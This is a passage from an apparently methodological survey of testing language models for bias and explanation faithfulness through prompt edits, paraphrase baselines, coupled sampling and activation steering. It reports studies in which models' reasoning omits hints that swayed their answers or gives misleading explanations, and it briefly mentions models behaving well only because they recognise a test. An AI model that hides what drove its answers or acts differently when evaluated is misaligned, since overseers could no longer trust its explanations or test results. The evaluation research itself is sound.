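1. Make the targeted edit and measure the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original prompt, changing the same share to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all miss, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the edited prompt and the paraphrase, and record the probability of each answer.
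4. For each case, measure how far each change moved those probabilities, and subtract the paraphrase's figure from the edit's.
5. Use a paired test to check whether the average difference is above zero.
6. If there is a reason to expect a shift in one direction, estimate it with a regression.

The simplest measure of change is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the answer changes. It misses any change in confidence that leaves the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of yes from 95 to 85 percent. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* does register such changes. If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

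JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where the sums run over the possible answers k. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the fall from 95 to 85 percent it is about 0.02.

Neither measure shows which way the answers moved. The regression does, using *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. For each case, the researchers subtract the log-odds after the paraphrase from the log-odds after the swap, and fit

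difference = β × direction + error

Direction is +1 if the swap changed the patient from a man to a woman and −1 if it did the reverse. The coefficient β is the average shift toward "yes" from making the patient a woman.

These measures can disagree sharply. In an invented example, a model decides whether each of four patients should visit a clinic. For each patient, the log-odds of a yes start at 0.8, a probability of 69 percent.

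| Patient | Swapped to | Log-odds after swap | Log-odds after paraphrase | Divergence, swap | Divergence, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 2 | Woman | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 3 | Man | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 4 | Man | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.009 | 0.043 |

The swaps flip no answers, while the paraphrases flip two and have an average divergence nearly four times as large. On both measures, gender matters less than wording. But the differences between swap and paraphrase are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each difference by the direction of its swap and averaging gives β = −0.5, because every swap made the model less willing to send a woman to the clinic than a man. Four patients are too few for a reliable estimate. With thousands of patients, the paraphrases' random shifts would average out and the −0.5 would remain.

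### Medical triage with a baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how four language models and 36 medical students responded to patient descriptions. A Llama model rewrote each description in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding colorful language such as "wow" and "really". The models and students then answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed resources such as a lab test. The paper concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they influenced the students.

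They based this conclusion on *mutual information*, which measures how much the answer to the original description reveals about the answer to the rewritten one. They chose it because the models gave nearly the same answer to every patient on some questions, which made averages uninformative. But near-uniform answers also limit mutual information. A model that recommends more resources for 99 patients in 100 can't score above about 0.08 bits, even if none of its answers change after the rewrite, while an equally consistent reader who says yes to half the patients scores 1 bit. The models' lower scores may therefore partly reflect how lopsided their answers were.

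Yang and colleagues reran the gender and style edits on 100 descriptions with two Llama models and added matched paraphrases for comparison. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. To limit false alarms, they divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, the number of tests for each measure and model. Only five tests met the corrected threshold, all for colorful language on the smaller model. They could not distinguish the effect of either gender edit from that of a paraphrase.

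The choice of baseline mattered a great deal for the style edits. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this baseline, hedging and colorful language often had significant effects. But those edits typically rewrote more than half the tokens, so much of the apparent effect may have come from the size of the edits.

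Among the edits that changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 of 196 matched paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. This makes the five positive results somewhat less convincing, but it doesn't weaken the null result for gender, because 98 percent of the paraphrases for the gender edits were within the tolerance.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect an effect when there was one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87 percent of cases and the larger in 96 percent, while paraphrases changed almost none. To check that the method didn't find effects where there should be none, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found no effect beyond the paraphrase, and the fifth was barely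 significant at the 0.05 level. These checks show that the method can tell a huge effect from a trivial one, but not how well it detects effects of the size that usually worries people.

### Professors and nurses

The regression showed a clear effect of gender in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and others published in 2019. Yang and colleagues selected 4,472 biographies, split equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They swapped the biographies' gendered words and asked two Qwen models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance could explain.

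If the model gave "professor" a probability of 50 percent for a biography, a shift of 0.5 would lower it to 38 percent. But the models were almost certain about most of these people, so the shift rarely changed an answer. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 30 biographies. An employer who used only the final answers would hardly notice the bias. The bias could matter more to an employer who ranked people by the model's score or had many borderline cases.

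Swapping in both directions also makes this estimate unusually robust. Suppose paraphrasing a biography makes "professor" slightly more likely, regardless of the subject. That lowers every difference between swap and paraphrase by the same amount, which cancels out because half the swaps count as +1 and half as −1. This may be why the larger model's estimate was nearly the same with paraphrases as the baseline (−0.485) as with an irrelevant sentence (−0.488).

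When every swap goes in the same direction, the effects of the baseline edits don't cancel out. Yang and colleagues ran the regression on Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, always changing a White patient to a Black or Asian one. For the older model GPT-2 Large, changing the patient to Asian gave a significant coefficient of −0.087 when the baseline was an irrelevant sentence, and −0.004 when it was a paraphrase. Changing the patient to Black gave +0.034 and +0.117, respectively. The change of race was the same under both baselines, so the 0.083 difference in each case comes entirely from how the baseline edits affected the model.

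### DiscrimEval and the missing sign

The most striking null result concerns DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions ranging from visas and loans to whether to go on a date. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had a language model write the decisions as templates in which "yes" always favors the person described. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, producing 9,450 prompts. They then compared Claude 2.0's log-odds of "yes" for each group with those for a white 60-year-old man.

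Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and it disfavored people over 60. When names replaced racial labels, the preferences were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the templates in other styles, including a bulleted list, an emotional plea and a sloppy message full of typos. The size of the preferences varied, but their direction mostly held. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just reacting to any change in the text, since random sensitivity would not keep favoring the same groups.

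Yang and colleagues ran the version with explicit labels on two Llama models. In the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of yes by 1.00 on average, which would raise a 50 percent chance of yes to 73 percent. A non-binary label raised the log-odds by 0.70, and a stated age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. But when the researchers compared 14 such changes with matched paraphrases, no difference was significant on either model.

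The 0 out of 14 does not refute a steady preference for Black applicants across the 70 decisions, because the tests did not measure direction. An appendix explains that all five measures show whether a label moved the answers further than a paraphrase did, but not whether it consistently moved them the same way. In the example with the four patients, such tests would miss a perfectly consistent disadvantage for women.

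Yang and colleagues could have tested for direction in DiscrimEval by averaging the 70 shifts for each label and checking whether that average differed from zero. Tamkin and colleagues' original analysis did something close to this. Yang and colleagues say the regression applies less directly to DiscrimEval because each comparison sets one category against a single reference profile. That isn't a strong reason to leave direction out, since their Q-Pain comparisons also changed every patient from one reference group to another, and they ran a regression there. They present their result as a re-analysis on different models, not as a contradiction of the result for Claude 2.0.

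A directional test still needs a check on wording, as the Q-Pain results show. The evaluator can paraphrase both versions of each prompt in the same way, then compute the gap between the white and the Black applicant within each wording. This subtraction removes any shift that the paraphrase causes equally for both applicants. If the gap keeps its sign across a dozen wordings, general sensitivity to edits is a poor explanation for it.

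### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may change the meaning. One patient in the medical data reports that her arms sometimes ache when she sneezes, and ends with "Should I be worried?!" To match a very heavy style edit, GPT-5.2 wrote a much longer paraphrase that ends by asking whether to be worried "or consider this urgent". A model that decides who should come to the clinic might reasonably react to that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes inflate the baseline, so a targeted edit needs a larger effect than it should to exceed it.

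Matching the number of tokens doesn't guarantee that two edits are equally disruptive either. The gender swap in the same message changed a single token, turning "28F" into "28M", and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Nobody knows whether that paraphrase disrupts the model as much as the incidental effects of the gender swap do. In Kong's tests on a search model, replacing one adjective with another moved scores more than twice as much as replacing one number word with another.

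The samples were also small. In the DiscrimEval comparison, each test used 70 decisions, and the smallest p-value on the larger model was 0.007, above the significance threshold of about 0.0036. Failing to find an effect in these tests is not evidence that there is none. Simulations by Yang and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure matters as much as the sample size. Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate and mutual information almost always missed.

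Even with perfect paraphrases and unlimited data, an attribute's effect can be smaller than the model's general sensitivity to edits and still be serious. Suppose rewording a patient's message flips 14 percent of referral decisions, half in each direction, while describing the patient as a woman removes a referral in 3 percent of cases and never adds one. Over 10,000 patients, rewording would add about as many referrals as it removes, while describing the patients as women would remove 300. Comparing flip rates would make gender look like the less important edit, even though it is the only one of the two that puts a group at a disadvantage.

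The baseline is more useful for diagnosing what is wrong with the model. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each flip 15 percent of answers, equally in both directions, then the model is unreliable for everyone, and its developers should work on making it stable. Treating the problem as gender bias would probably not help. The answer still depended on gender in those cases, and a patient whose diagnosis changed as a result has a legitimate complaint, but so does a patient whose diagnosis changed because they wrote "somewhat".

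### Removing the noise from sampling

Some changes in a model's output come only from random sampling. Yang and colleagues estimated these by sampling ten answers to each medical prompt at a temperature of 0.7. In 14 of the 24 combinations of four edits, three questions and two models, the edit changed the answers more than resampling the original prompt did. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. For example, swapping the patient's gender had effects beyond sampling noise on two of the three questions for the larger model, but neither effect exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but resampling the original prompt clearly can't replace comparing the edit with a paraphrase.

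*Coupled sampling* reduces this noise by generating both outputs with the same random draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* to compare models. They motivate it with two models that are identical, unknown to the evaluator. The models always agree when they share random draws, but with separate draws they sometimes disagree, and the evaluator may need many answers to establish that they are equally accurate.

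The same reasoning applies to two versions of a prompt. If Y and Y′ are the outcomes before and after an edit, then

Var(Y − Y′) = Var(Y) + Var(Y′) − 2 Cov(Y, Y′)

Separate draws make the covariance for a given prompt zero. Shared draws usually make it positive, which lowers the variance without changing the average effect. For the model that says yes to Emily with probability 0.6 and to Lakisha with probability 0.5, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 with separate draws and 0.09 with one shared random number. An evaluator would need 4,900 pairs of runs with separate draws, or 900 with shared draws, to estimate the gap with a standard error of one percentage point.

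In experiments on standard benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 percent fewer samples when the models were similar, but the reduction disappeared when the models were very different. An evaluator who can read the probabilities of a one-word answer doesn't need to sample at all, so the technique is mainly useful for longer outputs.

Sharing random draws changes any result that depends on how the outputs are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a judge model compare six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. With separate draws, an 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself. With shared draws, the original alone ranked first. A flip rate also depends on the pairing, so an evaluator who reports one should say how the draws were linked.

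### How the Gumbel method links two runs

A language model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens, so the evaluator needs a rule for applying the same randomness to different probabilities. The most common rule is the *Gumbel method*. For every possible token, the sampler takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To link two runs, the evaluator uses the same random numbers in both.

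The method has a property called *counterfactual stability*. If the original run picked token A, the altered run can pick another token B only if the edit raised B's probability relative to A's. Suppose the original probabilities of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, and the edit changes them to 0.7 and 0.3. If the original run picked A, the altered run must also pick A. With fresh random draws, it would pick B 30 percent of the time.

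*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* gives an example in which a Llama model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses her crew. The researchers changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. With new random draws, the story soon diverged from the original. When the model reused the original draws, the story repeated much of the beginning word for word before diverging, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. New random draws can't explain this change of ending, but sensitivity to any edit may, since changing the ship's name or the word "trusty" also altered the story.

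The same researchers used the method to look for bias. They had the model generate census records, then changed each person's sex while reusing the original draws. Income mostly stayed the same or moved in men's favor, even though the men and women in the original records had the same median income. This is a good reason to intervene and not just compare the groups, but it isn't a reason to reuse the draws in particular, because enough runs with fresh draws would have revealed the same average effect.

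### Whether this very output would have changed

Reused draws seem to promise something more, an answer for one particular person. Suppose the model said yes to Emily. Would that run have said yes if the name had been Lakisha? The probabilities of yes, 0.6 and 0.5, don't determine this. They are compatible with very different links between the two runs:

| Link between the runs | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Chance of a change |
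|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random number | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Separate random numbers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Opposite random numbers (u and 1 − u) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

In every row, Emily gets a yes 60 percent of the time and Lakisha 50 percent. The chance that a given run changes can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If we know that Emily got a yes, the chance that Lakisha would have got a no is one in six, one in two or five in six, depending on the row. Running the two prompts separately a million times would give more precise estimates of the 60 and the 50 but would not help us choose among the rows.

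If an evaluator knows the actual sampler and the number it drew, the question about this output has one answer. For example, the software might draw a number u between 0 and 1 and answer yes when u is below the probability of yes. If the logged u was 0.55, the software answered yes to Emily and would have answered no to Lakisha with the same u. If u was 0.3, it would have answered yes to both. The evaluator can confirm this by rerunning the program.

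The answer can depend on details of the sampler that seem irrelevant to fairness. Suppose a triage model recommends home care, a clinic visit or the emergency room with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an edit changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One common sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the one where a random number falls.

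| Sampler | Chance that a given run changes |
|---|---|
| Line, in the order home, clinic, emergency | 0.40 |
| Line, in the order clinic, home, emergency | 0.20 |
| Gumbel method | 0.25 |
| Fresh draws | 0.68 |

Listing the same three options in a different order doubles the share of patients whose recommendation would have changed, even though the model and its probabilities stay the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, give this sensitivity to order as a reason to avoid the line method. They also report a result about models that choose among more than two options by adding an independent random number to each option's fixed score and picking the highest total. If all the random numbers come from the same distribution, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the usual output probabilities. This is a good argument for the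 Gumbel method as a convention, but it can't show that a particular company's software works that way.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues say that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, implements the Gumbel method. An evaluator who runs an open model with this sampler can save the state of the random number generator and replay the draws. But many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and the guarantee of stability may then fail. Someone testing a hosted model usually has neither the sampler's code nor its random numbers.

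If the sampler is known but nobody saved the random draws, an algorithm from Ravfogel and colleagues can partly reconstruct them. It samples random numbers consistent with the tokens the model produced, then applies them to the altered model or prompt. If the model had a 0.6 probability of saying yes to Emily and did say yes, the draw u must have been between 0 and 0.6. The answer for Lakisha changes only if u was above 0.5, which has a probability of one in six. The result is only a probability that the answer changes, because the output doesn't reveal the exact value of u.

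Longer outputs raise a further problem, because the random draws are matched by position. If the altered run has one extra word in its second sentence, every later draw applies to a different word than it did in the original run. It is then hard to say in what sense reusing the same draws holds chance constant.

The same token can also mean different things before and after an edit. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a model playing an adventure game. It meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the altered game it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the random draws from the first game makes the model more likely to pick option 2 again, and so to act bravely where it had been cautious. This could also happen in an evaluation that reorders multiple-choice answers.

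Their remedy is to carry over the meaning of the choice rather than its token. They classify the original action as cautious or brave, infer the run's tendency toward caution, and choose an action in the new situation that fits. This gives more sensible counterfactuals and needs only samples from the model, but the evaluator has to choose the categories. If the evaluator had classified the actions as moving or staying still, the same run could have produced a different action in the encounter with the lion.

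## Checking a model's explanation by changing its input

Evaluators can also use edited prompts to test the reasons a model gives for its answers. Suppose a model turns down a job applicant named Lakisha Washington and explains that she has never managed anyone. The explanation implies that management experience would have helped her, so the evaluator adds some to her résumé and runs the model again. The explanation also suggests that her name made no difference, so the evaluator runs another test that changes only the name. If the experience doesn't help, or the new name does, the explanation was misleading.

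Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the answer. They have no independent record of that process, so tests that change the input check only what the explanation implies about the model's behavior.

### Hint tests

In the best-known version, the evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, she checks whether its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint.

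*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and others (2023), who found that cues such as a supposed expert's answer shifted models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and others (2025) tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. One hint stated that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, and another that the model had picked B in an earlier conversation. The five kinds of hint that added text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint for 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

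DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. Classifying the same responses with a second method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. Comparing disclosure rates from different studies is therefore risky.

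Young also counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, without a paraphrase baseline. The hint about an earlier conversation had the lowest disclosure rate of the five, 35.5 percent, but also the fewest switches, 650 out of 5,976 answers. If adding any sentence changed 9 percent of answers, spread evenly over the other three options, about 180 answers would switch to the hinted option by chance, more than a quarter of the 650. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have left nothing out. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to hit on the hinted answer by chance.

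### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits the hint may just be incomplete. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80 percent of the changed answers. They then asked whether the reasoning had contributed to those answers anyway.

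To find out, they gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was there. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that runs through the reasoning is

p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

For the professor hint, this difference was reliably nonzero for all three models on all three datasets, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

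So the reasoning had some effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention the hint isn't a false statement, but the omission could still mislead a reader. The hint may have led the model to write one-sided arguments for B, and those arguments may then have led it to answer B. Someone who read only the arguments would wrongly expect the model to choose B without the hint too.

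Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many explanations per question and counted how often at least one in a group of k mentioned the hint. For a small Gemma model and the professor hint, this share rose to nearly 90 percent with groups of 16, and they take the increase as a sign that single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each explanation mentions the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which grows with k for any p between 0 and 1. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13 percent of its explanations would reach 89 percent with groups of 16.

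### Edits to ordinary prompts

Hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might mention a planted hint but leave out whatever normally drives its answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the causes of a model's behavior in ordinary prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. One language model, the investigator, read another model's responses, picked out unexpected behavior and edited the prompt to find out what caused it.

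In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made it in 1 of 30.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded everything in between because of sampling noise. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50 percent has a standard error of about 13 points.

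The gap also removes moderate effects. When the prompt asked Gemma to look for bugs, its error rate fell from 87 to 43 percent. This 44-point drop would make the 30-point claim true, but it falls in the discarded range. The investigator's report nonetheless lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug because it was trying to be helpful. Karvonen and colleagues sensibly take their labels from the measured changes, not from these reports.

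They then filtered the claims. The numbers for Gemma were:

| Stage | Claims left |
|---|---|
| All claims, from 1,408 investigations | 4,433 |
| The mechanism is concrete, with equal numbers of true and false claims | 1,637 |
| An agent reproduced the result when it carried out the edit again | 1,433 |
| The edit changed only one factor | 1,294 |

For the last filter, a language model that was not shown the result compared the original and edited transcripts. It described the difference and flagged the edit as confounded if several things had changed. This should catch an edit in which the investigator accidentally deleted a paragraph while renaming a parameter. It is less likely to catch a single change that signals two things. For example, replacing Emily with Lakisha would probably pass as one change, although the names differ in apparent class as well as race.

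Karvonen and colleagues used the surviving claims to test explanations. They showed a predictor model the original transcript and asked whether each claim was true. A good explanation of the behavior should improve the predictor's accuracy, but neither the models' own explanations nor the output of three tools that describe a model's internal activity did. Models trained on the investigator's reports gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

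Changing the input also showed that a model's reasoning had left out an important cause. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Position clearly affected the choice, but popularity may have too. Putting an obscure show first would help to determine whether it did.

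### Real cases that differ slightly

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid invented edits. They use a template to turn each row of datasets about patients, employees and bank customers into a short description. They pair each row with another that differs in at most two features, for example two heart patients who differ only in age. The comparison is still an edit to the text, even though the second patient is a different person, because the model receives the same template with one or two entries changed.

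A predictor model sees the tested model's answer for the first case and guesses its answer for the second. It does this once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, five predictors were right 71.2 percent of the time on average without the explanation and 81.4 percent with it, a gain of about 36 percent. Gains for the 18 models tested ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

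GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. It was asked about a self-driving car that could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the number of deaths is equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

That case was invented, like all the car dilemmas in the study, and the employee dataset is synthetic too. The other five datasets contain real records, whose main advantage is that they are plausible. Mayne and colleagues show that an earlier method, which changes one feature at a time, can produce a cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. Because this is impossible, a model's response to her is poor evidence of how it responds to patients who could exist.

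If an evaluator compares two real patients who differ in both age and blood pressure, a difference in the model's answers doesn't show which of the two mattered. Some combinations of traits also never occur in real records, which is the same positivity problem that arises in studies of race. An evaluator who wants to know whether a name affected a particular decision is better off editing the name. Similar real cases are more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a model's explanation for one patient will help her predict its answers for the next.

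The gains are also weaker evidence of faithfulness than they first appear. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. It fell in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still produced 88 to 95 percent of the original gain, depending on the family. Another model could therefore have supplied most of what the predictors learned, without any access to the process behind the answer.

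The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model's own explanations help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this may be because they studied odd behavior on open-ended prompts, while Mayne and colleagues studied yes-or-no classifications. The strength of the predictors may matter too. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 to 12 points for the other three.

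### When two reasons are each enough

Most of these tests remove or replace one factor and see whether the behavior changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy to explain how this can go wrong. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

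Suppose a patient has chest pain and has also fainted. A triage model recommends the emergency room and cites the chest pain as the reason. The evaluator deletes the chest pain from the message, gets the same recommendation and concludes that the explanation was false. The table shows all four combinations of the two symptoms for this invented case, next to the measured error rates for Gemma and the randomNum function.

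| Factors present | Emergency recommended (chest pain, fainting) | Gemma's error rate (the names "max", "min") |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98% | 87% |
| Only the first | 96% | 7% |
| Only the second | 97% | 17% |
| Neither | 5% | 3% |

In the triage case, removing the chest pain lowers the rate by 1 point, removing the fainting lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 93. By the standard of Karvonen and colleagues, it is false that deleting either symptom alone changes the recommendation, but true that deleting both does.

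Gemma shows the opposite pattern, making the error mostly when both names are present. Replacing "max" alone lowers the error rate by 70 points, and replacing "min" alone lowers it by 80. These effects add up to 150 points, but replacing both names lowers the rate by only 84. An evaluator who tested each name separately would correctly find that both matter, but she couldn't divide the error between them.

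The interaction, here the first factor's effect with the second present minus its effect without it, makes the difference between the two cases explicit:

- Triage: (98 − 97) − (96 − 5) = −90
- Gemma: (87 − 17) − (7 − 3) = 66

A large negative value means that one factor can substitute for the other, and a large positive value means that each depends on the other.

Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since ten factors have 1,024 combinations. Mueller recommends a check that takes fewer, adding a factor where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Adding chest pain to the message of a patient with neither symptom raises the rate from 5 to 96 percent, an effect that removing symptoms did not show.

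Mueller is mainly concerned with the internal parts of models, and notes that several causes there usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But prompts often convey the same information in more than one way. A résumé may show that the applicant is a woman through her first name, the pronouns in a reference letter and a women's college. If an evaluator changes only the name and the score stays the same, the model may still be responding to her gender through the other two cues.

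Hint tests have the same limitation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) includes hints that point to the correct answer as well as to a wrong one. If the model would have given the correct answer anyway, removing a correct hint changes nothing, whether or not the model relied on it. In their own hint tests, Karvonen and colleagues treat the hint as having no effect in such cases, so they mark an explanation that credits the hint as wrong. That is fair if the explanation means that the answer would have been different without the hint, but it may be unfair if the explanation means only that the model used the hint.

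Deleting steps from a model's written reasoning raises the same problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that when a model reasons its way to an answer by several independent routes, no single step is necessary, so the reasoning will appear to have no effect on the answer.

Even the full table can't always show which reason the model used. In a variation on Mueller's example, Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's hits nothing. Similarly, a triage model could base its recommendation on chest pain and consider fainting only in patients without chest pain, while another model could weigh both symptoms in every patient. The two models could produce the same four percentages, but "because of the chest pain" would fully explain the first model's recommendation and only partly explain the second's.

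### Which claims an edit can refute

Whether a result refutes an explanation depends on what the explanation means. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) distinguishes features that are necessary for a model's output from features that are sufficient for it. "Because of the chest pain" could mean that the chest pain was necessary, that it was sufficient, or something weaker.

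| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Without the chest pain, the recommendation would have been different | The recommendation stays the same when only the chest pain is removed |
| Chest pain is enough for this recommendation | A patient with chest pain gets a different recommendation |
| The applicant's name made no difference | The answer changes when only the name is changed |
| The model avoids active measures whenever the numbers are equal | The model swerves in one such case |
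| Chest pain was one of the reasons | Chest pain makes no difference in any combination of the other facts |
| The model used the chest pain and ignored the fainting | None, if fainting would have been enough without the chest pain |

If the outputs are partly random, the evaluator has to compare rates over many runs instead of single answers. With that adjustment, one well-designed experiment can refute any of the first four claims. The fifth is much harder to refute, because there are usually too many combinations to test. Repeated failures to find an effect make it less credible but don't rule it out. The last claim is about the process inside the model, so testing it requires changing that process.

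Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation either. A model's explanation might cite an applicant's lack of experience, and adding experience might change the answer, even though changing her name would have changed it too.

A model's explanation might include the claim that the applicant's race played no role, even though replacing the name Lakisha with Emily reliably changes the decision from no to yes. This result refutes that claim only if the model was responding to the race that the names convey.

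## Changing the model instead of its input

Changing an applicant's name from Lakisha to Emily changes more than the applicant's apparent race. If a model has an internal representation of race, an evaluator with access to the network might change that representation directly and leave the prompt alone. Safety researchers have a similar problem when they want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, since it is hard to change whether a prompt looks like a test without changing anything else about it.

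### Steering, replacement and removal

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which every layer of the network updates. *Activation steering* adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually compute the vector from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs that set the same task but presented it either as a real user's request or as part of an evaluation. The average difference in activations gives a direction v, and the steered activations are

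h′ = h + αv

where h stands for the original activations and α for the strength and sign of the push.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. An evaluator could run the model on Greg's résumé and on Emily's, copy the part of the activations that she thinks represents gender from Emily's run into Greg's, and let Greg's run finish. She first has to find that part. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method. An invertible map converts the activations into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to represent a variable such as gender. The researcher replaces those few with their values from the other run and converts the result back.

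An older approach removes a concept by further training. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that labels the sentiment of political news, and ask whether the presence of Donald Trump affects the label. Deleting his name isn't enough, because the rest of the article probably still reveals whom it is about. Text generators at the time also couldn't reliably rewrite the article to be about someone else. So they trained a copy of the language model BERT to "forget" the chosen concept while still representing other concepts that tend to occur with it. They estimated the concept's effect as the difference between the classifier's outputs with the original BERT and with the trained copy. They also built datasets with counterfactual texts to compare their estimates with the real effects.

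Removing gender from a model's representations tests a different counterfactual from swapping names, because it compares a representation of a woman with one that has no gender rather than with one of a man. The researcher also has to list the concepts the model should keep, and for race or gender that list is as contestable as the choice of which résumé features to hold fixed.

### Woodward's conditions inside a network

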